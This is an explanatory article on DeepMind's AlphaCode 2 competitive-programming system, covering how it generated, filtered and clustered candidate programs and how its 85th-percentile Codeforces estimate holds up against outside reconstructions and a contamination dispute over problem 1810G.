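# AlphaCode 2: how it worked and what its 85th-percentile estimate means

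## What was AlphaCode 2, and what did it improve on?

AlphaCode 2 was a computer system that wrote programs to solve programming contest problems. Google DeepMind presented it on 6 December 2023, the day Google announced its Gemini family of language models. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), the system solved 43% of 77 problems from the contest site Codeforces. The team estimated that this would put it ahead of about 85% of entrants in those contests. The original AlphaCode, from 2022, solved 25% of the same problems, and the team estimated that it would rank ahead of 46% of entrants.

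These results are now dated. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a later Gemini model had performed at gold-medal level at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university teams. Solving 43% of the problems was still a large step in 2023, and judging how large requires some knowledge of how these contests work.

### How a Codeforces contest works

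In competitive programming, entrants write programs under a time limit and a server checks them automatically. Codeforces is one of the busiest sites for it. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) reported in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, the paper on the original system, that the site had more than 500,000 active users and that tens of thousands of people entered its weekly contests. The site's founder, who posts there as MikeMirzayanov, set the default format of two hours and five problems, all visible from the start. Organisers can change it, and the 12 contests on which DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 averaged more than six problems each.

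A problem statement describes a task, usually within a short story, and gives the exact input and output formats, the largest input the program must handle, and the time and memory limits. It ends with one or more example inputs and their correct outputs. These examples are the public tests, which any entrant can use.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with "Backspace", a problem of medium difficulty. The program receives two strings of lowercase letters, s and t. Someone types s letter by letter, and in place of any letter may press Backspace, which deletes the last letter on the screen, if there is one. The program must print YES if some choice of presses leaves exactly t, and NO otherwise. The public tests contain four pairs of strings. Pressing Backspace instead of the first and fourth letters of "ababa" leaves "ba", but no choice of presses leaves "bb". "aaa" cannot become "aaaa", while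 "aababa" can become "ababa".

The obvious program, which tries every combination of letters and Backspaces, would pass the public tests because the longest string there has six letters and only 64 combinations. But the problem statement allows strings of 100,000 letters and gives the program two seconds. Each extra letter doubles the number of combinations, so on a long string it would not come close to finishing in time.

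AlphaCode's solution works backwards from the end of both strings in a single pass. If the last letters match, the program crosses both off. If they differ, Backspace must replace the last letter of s, which also deletes the letter before it, so the program crosses off two letters of s and compares again. Once every letter of t is matched, the answer is YES, because Backspace can replace whatever remains at the front of s. With "ababa" and "bb", the program drops two letters, then two more, then the last one, without finding a match, so it prints NO.

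The hidden tests are meant to catch programs like the obvious one. They are a larger set that entrants do not see during the contest, and they determine whether a submission is correct. In an ordinary round, the server first runs each submission on a small part of that set, the "pretests", and shows the contestant the result immediately. It runs the full set after the contest, when a program that passed the pretests can still fail.

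Speed and accuracy both count towards the score. A 2024 guide by the Codeforces user djm03178 gives the formula for ordinary division 1 and division 2 rounds. If a problem starts out worth x points, the contest lasts d minutes, and a contestant solves the problem at minute t after w wrong submissions, the contestant earns

max(0.3x, x − ⌊120xt / 250d⌋ − 50w),

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A 1,000-point problem in a two-hour contest thus loses four points a minute. Someone who solves it after half an hour on the third try gets 1,000 − 120 − 100 = 780 points, and someone who solves it at the same moment on the tenth try gets 430. However late or clumsy the solution, it never earns less than 30% of the starting value. "Educational" rounds and those for the lowest divisions use a simpler scheme: contestants rank by the number of problems solved, and ties go to the one with the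 smaller penalty, which is the time taken on each solved problem plus ten minutes for every wrong submission before it.

These rules don't limit how many times someone can submit. The researchers limited both AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 to ten submissions per problem, as a stand-in for the penalty for wrong answers.

Codeforces computes a user's rating from their placings in rated contests, using a system similar to chess Elo ratings. Each title covers a range of ratings. In 2015, Codeforces redrew these ranges, making Expert 1600 to 1899 and Candidate Master 1900 to 2199. In 2018, MikeMirzayanov lowered the threshold for the next title, Master, to 2100, so Candidate Master has since ended at 2099. The 1900 threshold also separates division 2, for lower-rated users, from division 1. In October 2015, about 8% of active users were rated above 1900.

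The divisions overlap a little. Since the 2018 change, anyone rated below 2100 can compete officially in a round held only for division 2. When the site runs separate rounds for the two divisions at the same time, users rated 1900 or more go to the harder division 1 round. A "1+2" contest is a single round open to everybody.

### The original AlphaCode

DeepMind unveiled the first AlphaCode in February 2022, according to The Decoder's *AlphaCode 2 is the hidden champion of Google's Gemini project*, and the AlphaCode paper later made the cover of *Science* (DeepMind, 2022). Earlier language models had solved only a few percent of contest problems. AlphaCode generated a huge number of candidate programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the public tests, and submitted at most ten of the rest.

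To compare AlphaCode with human programmers, Li and colleagues used all ten Codeforces contests held between 1 and 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. They simulated a live entry in each, submitted AlphaCode's chosen programs to the real Codeforces judge, and calculated where its score would have placed it. On average it ranked in the top 54.3%, ahead of about 46% of entrants.

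The results behind that average ranged from the top 20.9% in AlphaCode's best contest to the top 73.9% in its worst. The average also depends on how long AlphaCode is assumed to take, since a system that generates programs on more chips finishes sooner and loses fewer points. It would have been the top 48.4% with the smallest possible time penalties and the top 77.2% with the largest. AlphaCode mostly solved the easier problems in each contest, though it solved one with a difficulty rating of 1800. It needed an average of 2.4 submissions per solved problem. In two further runs without the ten-submission limit, it reached the top 48.8% but needed 28.8 submissions per solved problem.

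The same performance gave AlphaCode an estimated Codeforces rating of 1238, which is low in the "Pupil" band, the second from the bottom. This was higher than the rating of 72% of users who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months, whereas AlphaCode beat 46% of the field in a typical contest. The two percentiles differ because they use different comparison groups. Li and colleagues suspect that stronger users compete more often, which would make the field in a typical contest stronger than the full set of recent users.

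Modest as a rating of 1238 looks, the researchers knew of no earlier computer system that had been competitive with human entrants at all.

### The 2023 system

In *Introducing Gemini*, the launch post, the heads of Google and Google DeepMind presented AlphaCode 2 as an example of a more specialised system built on Gemini (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023). Gemini came in three sizes: Ultra, Pro and Nano, from largest to smallest. Rémi Leblond led the work on AlphaCode 2, with Felix Gimeno and Florent Altché as technical leads, and the report lists 30 contributors and advisers. Six of them, including Leblond and Gimeno, had been among the 13 joint first authors of the 2022 paper.

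AlphaCode 2 kept the general approach of the first AlphaCode. It generated up to a million candidate programs per problem, narrowed them down in several steps, and submitted no more than ten. The main change was in the models. The researchers had built their own for the first AlphaCode, with up to 41 billion parameters, and trained them from scratch on public code, then on contest problems. For AlphaCode 2 they started from Gemini Pro, a general-purpose language model, and fine-tuned it separately to write candidate programs and to estimate which candidates were correct.

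Google DeepMind calls the switch to Gemini "key" to the result. That is plausible, but the team also changed the training data and added the second of those two jobs, and it published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

The test covered 77 problems from 12 recent contests, each with more than 8,000 participants, from division 2 or the harder "1+2" class. The report gives only percentages, but AlphaCode 2's 43% is about 33 problems, against about 19 for the original AlphaCode. The ratio is 1.7, which the team also describes, a little generously, as close to a doubling. The first AlphaCode's most quoted solve rate, 34.2%, isn't comparable with the 43% because it comes from a different, older set of problems, on which Li and colleagues tuned and compared their models.

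The team estimated that AlphaCode 2 reached the 85th percentile on average, between Expert and Candidate Master, though turning solved problems into a rank takes several further assumptions. That percentile would mean a rating somewhere near 1900, but the team published no rating to compare directly with the original AlphaCode's 1238. In its two best contests, AlphaCode 2 finished ahead of more than 99.5% of participants. When human programmers specified extra properties that a correct program should have, the average rose above the 90th percentile. The team also found that AlphaCode 2 could match the original with about 100 candidates per problem instead of a million, which is the basis for the claim that it is 10,000 times more efficient.

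Google was less consistent about the original AlphaCode's performance. The AlphaCode 2 report puts it ahead of 46% of competitors, in line with the 2022 paper. The launch post rounds this up to "nearly 50%", and Google's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the model family, rounds it up to 50%. The rounding makes the old system look slightly better, and the improvement slightly smaller, than the team's own figures do.

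### What Google published, and which Gemini it used

In 2022 the researchers released their dataset of contest problems, a table of AlphaCode's placing in each of the ten contests, and the names of the three Codeforces accounts they had used, so anyone could look up the submitted programs and the judge's verdicts. The 2023 report on AlphaCode 2 was only seven pages long and came without the model or code. It does not identify the 12 contests or include a table of which problems the system solved. Kukołowicz, writing for the programming site Bulldogjob, told readers who wanted to try AlphaCode 2 that they could not, because it was an internal DeepMind project.

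Cost was one obstacle to a release. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the system needed a lot of trial and error and was too expensive to run at scale. The company said it was working to bring the system's abilities into the Gemini models themselves.

AlphaCode 2 wrote only C++, because the team had found that its C++ programs were better. TechCrunch mistakenly reported at the launch that it also wrote Python, Java and Go, languages that Pichai and Hassabis had listed for Gemini in general.

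More importantly, Google's own documents conflict over which model AlphaCode 2 used. The AlphaCode 2 report says the system ran on Gemini Pro. It adds that the team "suspect" the larger Gemini Ultra would bring further improvement, which suggests they had no Ultra result to report. Yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini Ultra* product page credits Ultra with state-of-the-art performance "when integrated into AlphaCode 2". The Gemini technical report contains both accounts. Its section on complex reasoning systems describes AlphaCode 2 as a specialised version of Gemini Pro and attributes the 85th percentile to that version, but an earlier passage on Ultra's coding skill refers to measuring Ultra's performance as part of systems such as AlphaCode 2.

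Google may have run AlphaCode 2 with Ultra and never published the score, but loose wording in a busy launch week would explain the product page equally well. The detailed accounts agree that AlphaCode 2 used Gemini Pro, so the 43% and the 85th percentile are results for Pro. None of these documents gives a figure for AlphaCode 2 with Ultra.

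## How did AlphaCode 2 get from a problem to ten submissions?

AlphaCode 2 solved contest problems by search. For each problem, its models wrote up to a million candidate programs from scratch, and they never repaired one that had failed a test. To solve the problem, the system needed at least one correct candidate and had to pick it out without access to the hidden tests.

### Training the policy models

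Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini Pro in two rounds to produce the policy models, which write the candidate programs. The first round used an enlarged version of CodeContests, the dataset released with the original AlphaCode. The enlarged version contained about 15,000 problems and 30 million programs by human contestants. The team varied the training settings, which produced a family of models. The second round added a few training steps on a different, higher-quality dataset, whose size and contents the team did not publish.

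CodeContests grew mostly by adding programs. The 2022 version had 13,328 training problems with about 920 programs each, or roughly 12 million programs in total. The new version had about an eighth more problems but more than twice as many programs. When Li and colleagues varied the size of the original dataset, adding problems raised the solve rate more than adding programs for the same problems did. The first-round data therefore probably explains only a modest part of AlphaCode 2's improvement. The second dataset could have mattered more, but nobody outside the company can check.

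In both rounds the team trained the models with GOLD, a method that Pang and He (2020) introduced in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* for tasks such as summarising and translation. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token (a short chunk of text) in every training example. To do well at this, a model must give some probability to every way people have solved a problem, including the odd ones. Pang and He call this high recall. A contest entrant needs high precision instead, because one of ten submissions has to be right and it doesn't matter how many other valid solutions it could have written.

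GOLD shifts the balance by weighting each token by the probability that the model already gives it. Li and colleagues write the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model's parameters θ, as

∇L(θ) = −Σ P(s) ∇log P(s).

The sum runs over the tokens s of a solution, and P(s) is the model's probability for token s, given the problem and the tokens before it. Without the factor P(s), this would be the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning.

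The factor P(s) comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. Pang and He wanted the model to learn from human outputs instead, so they had to weight each one by the model's probability of producing it divided by the humans' probability. Because the humans' probability is unknown, they treated all training examples as equally likely, which makes the denominator a constant and leaves only P(s). They also applied the weight token by token, because multiplying the ratios along a whole sequence made training slower and more fragile.

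Suppose that 60% of the human-written programs for a problem begin by sorting the input, 30% begin with a loop and 10% with a recursive function. Ordinary training pulls the model towards the same 60:30:10 split. But P(s) ∇log P(s) equals ∇P(s), so pure GOLD maximises the average probability that the model gives to the human's choice, which is highest when the model always begins with a sort.

For AlphaCode, Li and colleagues used a milder version that replaced the weight P(s) with max(√P(s), 0.05) to keep training stable. In the example, the square root would lead to a split of about 78:20:2, which favours the common approach without eliminating the others. The floor of 0.05 lets the model learn a little even from tokens it rates very unlikely. Google DeepMind has not published AlphaCode 2's exact variant of GOLD.

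A model trained for precision gets worse at predicting what people write. In Pang and He's question-writing task, the best version of GOLD raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human-written answer, from 14.2 to 16.1. The same model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts human text, rose from 29 to 158. Li and colleagues also found that, after about 50,000 training steps, an early AlphaCode model became worse at predicting human solutions to unseen problems, yet its solve rate kept rising. They suspect it was moving probability from unusual solutions to typical ones.

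This trade is less obviously right for a system that draws a million samples. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) derives a training objective for models that get N attempts and need one correct answer. Under that objective, an example has almost no further influence once the model's probability of producing it exceeds about 1/N, so training concentrates on answers that the model rarely gives, which is the opposite of what GOLD does. However, the 2025 objective assumes that every attempt counts, whereas AlphaCode 2 could submit only ten of its samples.

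Later work on single answers supports GOLD's approach, at least for strong models. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also multiplied each token's loss by its probability in *On the Generalization of SFT*, which cites GOLD as a forerunner. This raised a small maths model's average score from 15.9% to 31.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 18.0%. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Log Likelihood* that such weighting helps when the model is already strong in the subject and hurts when it is weak. Gemini Pro was presumably trained on a lot of code, so GOLD may have suited it.

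### Drawing a million samples

GOLD makes a model's samples less varied, so the team had to restore variety in other ways. It split the sampling budget evenly across the family of policy models, so that one model might find a solution that another missed. Results from the original AlphaCode suggest that this helps only a little, and only if the models are about equally good. Pooling samples from the two largest AlphaCode models raised the solve rate from 34.2% to 35.5% on the problems used for tuning, but brought no clear gain on the later test problems. Adding a much weaker model lowers the solve rate because it uses part of the budget.

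The team also gave each sample a random temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. The original AlphaCode used one fixed temperature.

Finally, the prompts contained a random difficulty rating and random tags. Codeforces tags its problems with methods that may solve them, such as "greedy" or "number theory", but publishes tags and ratings only after the contest. The policy models had learned to write programs to match these labels, so random labels made them try random approaches. Li and colleagues tried a problem where the program must find two different numbers, from 2 up to a given prime P, that leave the same remainder when they divide P. AlphaCode solved it 29 times in about 2,000 samples with the tag "number theory", and 9 times with "brute force".

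Varying the tags randomly across samples helped AlphaCode at least as much as using the true tags. With about a thousand samples per problem, its 1-billion-parameter model solved 13.5% of problems when each sample had its own random tags and 13.3% when every sample had the true ones. When all samples for a problem shared one random set of tags, the rate fell to 11.9%.

### From a million programs to ten

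The system compiled every program and ran it on the public tests. Fewer than 5% of the samples failed to compile. In all, filtering removed about 95% of the samples, leaving an average of 50,000 per problem. With the original AlphaCode's largest model, about 7,300 per million samples passed filtering, though on different problems. AlphaCode 2 kept more partly because more of its programs compiled, whereas only about 62% of the C++ programs from one of the original models had.

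Individual problems probably differ widely from the average of 50,000. In the 2022 tests, only slightly more than a third of the problems had a pass rate clearly above zero. For about 8% of all the problems, none of a million samples from the largest model passed the public tests.

Many of the surviving programs were the same solution written in different ways, and submitting several versions of one solution would have wasted attempts. AlphaCode 2 therefore used a separate model to write new test inputs for each problem, ran the surviving programs on them, and put programs that gave the same outputs in the same cluster. The correct outputs were unknown, but clustering only required comparing the programs' outputs with each other.

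Take "Backspace", the problem of whether typing s with some Backspaces can leave t. Here are five programs that would all pass its public tests, with their answers on three new inputs:

| Program | Method | s = abc, t = a | s = abc, t = b | s = abc, t = c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works backwards through both strings | YES | NO | YES |
| 2 | Same method, written differently | YES | NO | YES |
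| 3 | Tries every combination of key presses | YES | NO | YES |
| 4 | Checks whether s ends with t | NO | NO | YES |
| 5 | Checks whether t appears in s as an unbroken block | YES | YES | YES |

Programs 1, 2 and 3 form one cluster, while 4 and 5 each form their own. The largest cluster has the right answers. Large clusters tend to be correct because correct programs have to agree with each other, whereas wrong programs can be wrong in many different ways. Li and colleagues suggested this explanation after finding that AlphaCode did best when it submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. But if thousands of samples had made program 4's mistake, they would have formed a large cluster too.

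Program 3 gives the right answers but is too slow to pass the hidden tests. Clustering can't separate it from programs 1 and 2 unless the generated inputs include long strings.

AlphaCode 2 kept the ten largest clusters of programs. A scoring model, which was a second fine-tuned version of Gemini Pro, then estimated from 0 to 1 how likely each program in them was to be correct. The system submitted the highest-scoring program from each cluster. Because the scoring model chose only within these ten clusters, the system could not submit a correct program from the eleventh-largest.

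For a typical problem, the system narrowed 1,000,000 samples to about 50,000, then to ten clusters and ten programs. The researchers submitted the programs one at a time and stopped at the first correct one.

The original AlphaCode followed the same sequence, with these differences:

| Step | AlphaCode | AlphaCode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | DeepMind's own code models | Gemini Pro |
| Fine-tuning | GOLD with a softened weight, on one dataset | GOLD in an unpublished variant, on two datasets |
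| Sampling | Half Python, half C++; fixed temperature | C++ only; random temperature |
| Filtering | Removed about 99% | Removed about 95% |
| Clustering | By outputs on 50 generated inputs | By outputs on generated inputs, number unpublished |
| Choice within a cluster | Random | Highest score from the scoring model |

### How much did each part contribute?

The closest published evidence is an ablation (a test of a system's separate parts) that Li and colleagues ran on the original AlphaCode's 1-billion-parameter model. They started with plain fine-tuning and added parts one at a time, so each row below includes everything above it. The columns show the solve rate with at most ten submissions chosen from a thousand samples (10@1K) and from a million (10@1M).

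| Part added | 10@1K | 10@1M |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Extra training on filling in blanked-out text | 6.6% | 20.7% |
| Tempering, which limits overfitting | 7.7% | 21.9% |
| Tags and difficulty ratings | 6.8% | 22.4% |
| Labels for correct and incorrect programs | 10.6% | 23.2% |
| GOLD | 12.4% | 24.2% |
| Clustering | 12.2% | 28.4% |

Clustering brought the largest gain, 4.2 percentage points, at a million samples. At a thousand it brought none, because only about 0.6% of this model's samples passed the public tests, leaving about six programs, and the system could submit them all. Selection matters only when more than ten programs pass. AlphaCode 2, with 5% of its samples passing, would reach that point after about 200 samples.

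GOLD, by contrast, added less as the number of samples grew: 1.8 points at a thousand samples and 1.0 at a million, where the confidence intervals with and without it overlap. This fits the worry that concentrating on likely programs is less useful when a system can draw enough samples to include unlikely ones.

These gains don't carry over directly to AlphaCode 2. Even in the original system, clustering added only 2.4 points for the largest model, from 31.8% to 34.2%. Google DeepMind credits Gemini Pro with significant gains in both writing and scoring programs, but gives no figures. It is unknown how much of the improvement came from Gemini, the new data and the scoring model. Li and colleagues found that AlphaCode solved far fewer problems with ten submissions than it would have with perfect selection, so the scoring model had room to help.

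### When the public tests are weak

The design depends on the public tests because they eliminate most of the samples. How well they catch wrong programs varies from problem to problem. If the answer is a large number, a wrong program will hardly ever print it by luck. The public tests for "Backspace" have only four YES or NO answers, so a program that guessed at random would pass one time in 16. Programs 4 and 5, which are plausible but wrong, also pass. With a million samples, thousands of wrong programs can pass, and if their clusters are larger than that of the correct programs, they can fill all ten submissions.

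Google DeepMind acknowledges that AlphaCode 2 relies heavily on being able to filter out obviously bad programs. Horace He, who posts on Codeforces as Chilli, found that it had made many wrong submissions even though they had passed the public tests. It also never solved one problem rated only 1200, despite many attempts. Horace He guesses that the public tests for that problem were uninformative, which would be more common among harder problems.

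Filtering can also discard correct programs when a problem has more than one acceptable output. In the remainder problem above, with P = 17, the pairs (2, 16) and (3, 5) are both right, so a filter that accepts only one rejects correct programs that print the other. Clustering would also separate correct programs that print different pairs. The AlphaCode 2 report's claim that a program whose output differs from the expected one "could not have been correct" therefore isn't true of every problem. Li and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the problems on which they tuned AlphaCode had more than one acceptable output. In their Codeforces tests, they replaced the example outputs given in such problems with the most common ones. This affected about five of the problems AlphaCode solved and, they acknowledged, gave it a slight advantage. The AlphaCode 2 report doesn't explain how the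 newer system handled such problems.

People can make up for weak public tests by specifying extra properties that a program must have, which work as additional filters. The extra properties took the system above the 90th percentile in a setting that the team called "AlphaCode 2 + human". Pichai and Hassabis presented this as programmers collaborating with the system. For "Backspace", a programmer might require that "abc" can become "a", which removes program 4, or that the program finish quickly on very long strings, which removes program 3.

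Extra filters can't create a correct program, so if the samples were the same in both settings, the improvement came from correct programs that the automatic selection had missed or had submitted only after several wrong ones. In that case, selection as well as program writing limited AlphaCode 2's performance. The report doesn't say who the programmers were, which properties they added or how long they took, and it gives no score for the same people working alone. Without that score, we can't tell how much of the team's performance was due to AlphaCode 2.

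## How was the 85th percentile estimated, and does it hold up?

The team ran AlphaCode 2 on 12 contests that had already ended, rather than entering it in live ones. They submitted up to ten programs per problem to the Codeforces judge and estimated where the system's scores would have placed it among the people who had competed. The 43% solve rate follows directly from the judge's verdicts. To get a percentile, the team also had to decide how long the system would have taken and how to combine the results of the 12 contests into one number.

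### From twelve scores to one percentile

On Codeforces, a problem earns fewer points the later it is solved. The team assumed that AlphaCode 2 would work through the problems from easiest to hardest and finish sampling for the last one at the two-hour mark. If each problem gets an equal share of the time, a six-problem contest allows 20 minutes for each, and a correct first submission to a 1,000-point opening problem would earn 920 points.

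The simulation for the first AlphaCode was more detailed. Li and colleagues modelled 7,500 of Google's AI chips drawing samples for the length of each contest. The system submitted programs once enough samples had passed the public tests. If too few had passed, it submitted at fixed times, which were 12, 60 and 108 minutes into a two-hour contest. The researchers added two minutes for clustering.

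To combine the contests, Google DeepMind divided each person's score by the best human score in the same contest, which gives a number from 0 to 1. It plotted these normalised scores against the contestants' percentiles and averaged the curves from the 12 contests. Then it averaged AlphaCode 2's normalised scores and found the percentile at which the human curve reaches that average, which is marked on the graph as 87%. The team used 85% in the text, presumably to be cautious, since it describes the system in the graph's caption as "comfortably above" the 85th percentile.

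The team averaged the scores before looking up the percentile, and this order affects the result. The human curve steepens near the top because a few contestants score far more than everyone else. Suppose two contests have the same curve, with normalised scores of 0.10 at the 50th percentile, 0.40 at the 90th and 0.70 at the 99th. A system that scores 0.70 in one contest and 0.10 in the other averages 0.40, which puts it at the 90th percentile. Averaging its two percentiles instead would give 74.5.

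| | Normalised score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Contest A | 0.70 | 99 |
| Contest B | 0.10 | 50 |
| Average | 0.40 | 74.5 |

The two percentiles average 74.5, but the average score, 0.40, corresponds to the 90th percentile on the human curve. One excellent result raised the average score that high even though the system was mediocre half the time.

AlphaCode 2's results were uneven in this way. It beat more than 99.5% of participants in its two best contests, and the team did not publish its placings in the other ten. A plain average of the 12 percentiles would probably have been below 87, but nobody can calculate how far below without those ten placings. The plain average would be 85 if the other ten percentiles averaged about 82.

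The comparison with the original AlphaCode has a related problem. In 2022, Li and colleagues averaged the percentiles directly. The 2023 graph shows the original system at 46%, which matches its 2022 result to the nearest point even though the contests were different. The team labelled this figure "estimated" but didn't say whether they had recalculated it. If they reused the 2022 figure, the 46% and the 85% are different kinds of average, and the gap between them is somewhat too large.

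### Horace He's reconstruction

The team didn't publish the names of its accounts, but Horace He found them on Codeforces. The names followed a pattern, usually with an animal in it, and the accounts submitted to the same 12 contests in batches. He picked one batch, from the evening of 25 October 2023, and recorded which problems the system had solved and how many wrong submissions it had made before solving each one. He then applied the team's time assumption and searched each contest's leaderboard for the rating that matched the resulting score. In contest 1837, for example, three solved problems and 118 penalty points matched a rating of 1104.

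He skipped one contest. In the other 11, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems, which suggests that he had found a representative run. Its average rating was 1630, which he rounded to about 1650 in his summary. That is roughly 400 points higher than the original AlphaCode's rating.

Horace He's figure is also near the bottom of the Expert range, whereas Google DeepMind placed the system near 1900, at the border with Candidate Master. Could the difference be luck? *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark that rates language models on Codeforces problems, found that most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points from one contest to the next. When a model solves only a few problems, solving one more can change its rating a lot. With that much variation, an average over 11 contests has a standard error of about 90 to 150 points, so 1900 is about two to three standard errors above He's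 figure.

The result also depends on the choice of average. A commenter on his post suggested using the median, and gave 1778 as the rating at which a person would beat the system half the time. As a description of a typical contest, an average of ratings is too low because very bad contests, such as the one at 1104, pull it down, and an average of normalised scores is too high because very good contests pull it up.

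The 85th percentile can still be about right even if the Codeforces title is too generous. On *CodeElo*'s scale for November 2024, a rating of 1478 put someone at the 85th percentile of Codeforces users, 1630 to 1650 at around the 91st or 92nd, and 1900 at around the 97th. The field in a typical contest is probably stronger, so someone rated 1650 would beat a smaller share of it. That makes 85% plausible, but a rating of 1900 is harder to defend.

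Even the lower rating was partly due to speed. In Codeforces Round 880, AlphaCode 2 performed at a rating of 2196, but Horace He found that everyone from there down to 1640 had solved the same problems. AlphaCode 2 placed above most of them because it solved easy problems quickly. He thought this advantage was fair in a sense, since speed is part of the contest, but it is weak evidence of how hard a problem the system could solve. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), another benchmark, estimates that assuming a model types infinitely fast adds 200 to 300 points to its rating.

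The difficulty of the problems AlphaCode 2 solved gives a better idea of what it can do. Codeforces rates each problem after the contest so that a contestant with the same rating has an even chance of solving it. In Horace He's reconstruction, the hardest problems AlphaCode 2 solved were rated 3200, 2200, 2100, 1800 and 1700, and the others it solved were rated 1600 or below.

### The choice of contests

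Google DeepMind did not say how many of the 12 contests were division 2 and how many were "1+2". Horace He found that 11 were division 2, which the strongest users cannot enter officially. Beating 85% of entrants is therefore easier in those contests than in division 1.

He had other doubts about the contests used. The team did most of its runs in October and November 2023, but the latest contest was from June. The contests also weren't consecutive, since the set included 1841 and 1845 but skipped 1844. This example is weak, because contest numbers do not always follow the dates. A more serious problem is contest 1814, which became unrated halfway through. Many contestants probably stopped trying then, which would have improved AlphaCode 2's placing.

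The choice of contests can change a rating substantially, even within one division. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave the language model DeepSeek v3.1 a rating of 2242 based on one division 2 contest and 1898 based on another. The model scored 2070 for division 2 and 948 for division 4, the easiest. Nothing suggests that Google DeepMind picked contests because AlphaCode 2 did well in them, but the team did not give a selection rule that would exclude this.

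The team also tested repeatedly on the same 12 contests. A team that adjusts its system between runs can fit it to the test problems, or can report its luckiest run. Horace He's evidence is reassuring about the second risk. He checked every problem that his chosen run had failed to solve. Other AlphaCode 2 runs had solved only two of them, and those runs failed on other problems, so the 43% didn't come from an unusually lucky run. His check can't show whether the team had tuned its settings to these contests.

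The 2022 test left less room for choosing contests, because Li and colleagues used every large contest in a four-week period. They evaluated AlphaCode three times, and it ranked in the top 60.3%, 50.8% and 51.9%, which average to the 54.3% they reported. The three runs used the same samples in a different order, with new inputs for clustering, so runs with new samples might have differed more.

In one of those contests, number 1615, AlphaCode's ranking varied widely between runs, even though it solved only the easiest problem within ten submissions in each of three runs. In two runs it solved the problem on its first submission, within three minutes, and ranked in the top 47% and 49%. In the other it made four wrong submissions, took ten minutes, and ranked in the top 91%. For AlphaCode 2, Google DeepMind published a single percentile and didn't report the spread between runs.

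### The sampling error of 43%

A fair selection of 12 contests would still leave an element of chance, because 77 problems are a small sample of all the problems the system might have faced. For a solve rate p on n independent problems, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.43 × 0.57 / 77) ≈ 0.056,

or 5.6 percentage points. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 54%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that intervals from this formula are often too narrow on small tests, and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 33 solved problems out of 77, the Wilson interval is also 32% to 54%.

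Both calculations assume that the problems are independent, which isn't quite true. Problems in one contest tend to share authors, which would make the real uncertainty larger. But each contest also runs from easy problems to hard ones, which would make it smaller.

We can be much more confident that AlphaCode 2 improved on the original AlphaCode than about the size of the improvement. Both systems faced the same 77 problems, so an easy set would have helped both. Even if we ignore this and treat the two results as independent, the 18-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors.

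### The dispute over problem 1810G

The 3200-rated problem was 1810G, from the only "1+2" contest in the set. Google used it to demonstrate AlphaCode 2 on the Gemini website. The system's success is surprising because most of the world's best competitors fail to solve this problem, while AlphaCode 2 needed seven submissions to solve the second problem, B, in the same contest.

Codeforces users suspected contamination. The organisers' solution had been online for about eight months, and some of AlphaCode 2's programs used the same variable names as that solution and almost the same core loops. Several programs people wrote during the contest were organised quite differently. Other users replied that the solution is so short that many correct programs are bound to look alike.

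Rémi Leblond, who led the project, answered on Twitter that the models had never seen the problem, its solutions or its tutorial. He wrote that the fine-tuning data ended well before the contest and that searches of Gemini's pretraining data had found no trace of the problem. The team's recitation checks, which test whether a model can reproduce a text from memory, were also negative. Before fine-tuning, the model could not solve the problem.

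Leblond also explained why the public submissions looked suspicious. They were similar because they all came from one cluster, which the team was resubmitting while it debugged the system. The first submission was correct because the problem has unusually thorough public tests, so few wrong programs survived filtering. Before filtering, the share of correct programs was several orders of magnitude lower than on problems from the training set. The team added on Codeforces that AlphaCode 2 solved nearly 100% of the problems it had trained on.

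The low raw solve rate is the best evidence against contamination, since a model that had memorised the answer should have produced it often. It isn't conclusive, because the model might have only weakly memorised the organisers' solution if it appeared just once in the pretraining data, whereas each training problem came with a great many human programs. Leblond said he could reveal little about the pretraining data, so outsiders had to take the searches on trust.

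The date cutoff is a meaningful safeguard if the team applied it correctly. In 2022, Li and colleagues took one solution from each training problem and tried them all on the problems they had set aside for tuning. The copied programs solved 4.1% of those problems when the two sets had been divided at random, and none when they had been divided by date.

Removing 1810G would only lower AlphaCode 2's solve rate from 43% to 42%. The removal could affect the percentile more, because hard problems carry more points and the team averaged scores before ranking them.

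Many users asked why the team hadn't entered a live contest. New problems have no published solutions to copy, and a series of live entries, announced in advance, would also have removed the doubts about the choice of contests, the repeated runs and the simulated time. One contest would not have been enough, because ratings vary so much from one to the next. Live entries would still not have revealed how AlphaCode 2 solved 1810G.

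### The 85th percentile of whom?

Later systems came with percentiles of their own, and it is tempting to line them up. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives ratings and percentiles for o1-preview and o1, two models that reason at length before answering. The comparison groups differ:

| System | Rating | Percentile | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | 1238 | 72nd | Users who had entered a contest in the previous six months |
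| AlphaCode | 1238 | 46th | Entrants in ten contests in December 2021 |
| AlphaCode 2 | 1630–1650 (Horace He's estimate) | 85th | Entrants in 12 contests, 11 of them division 2 |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | Active Codeforces users |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | Active Codeforces users |

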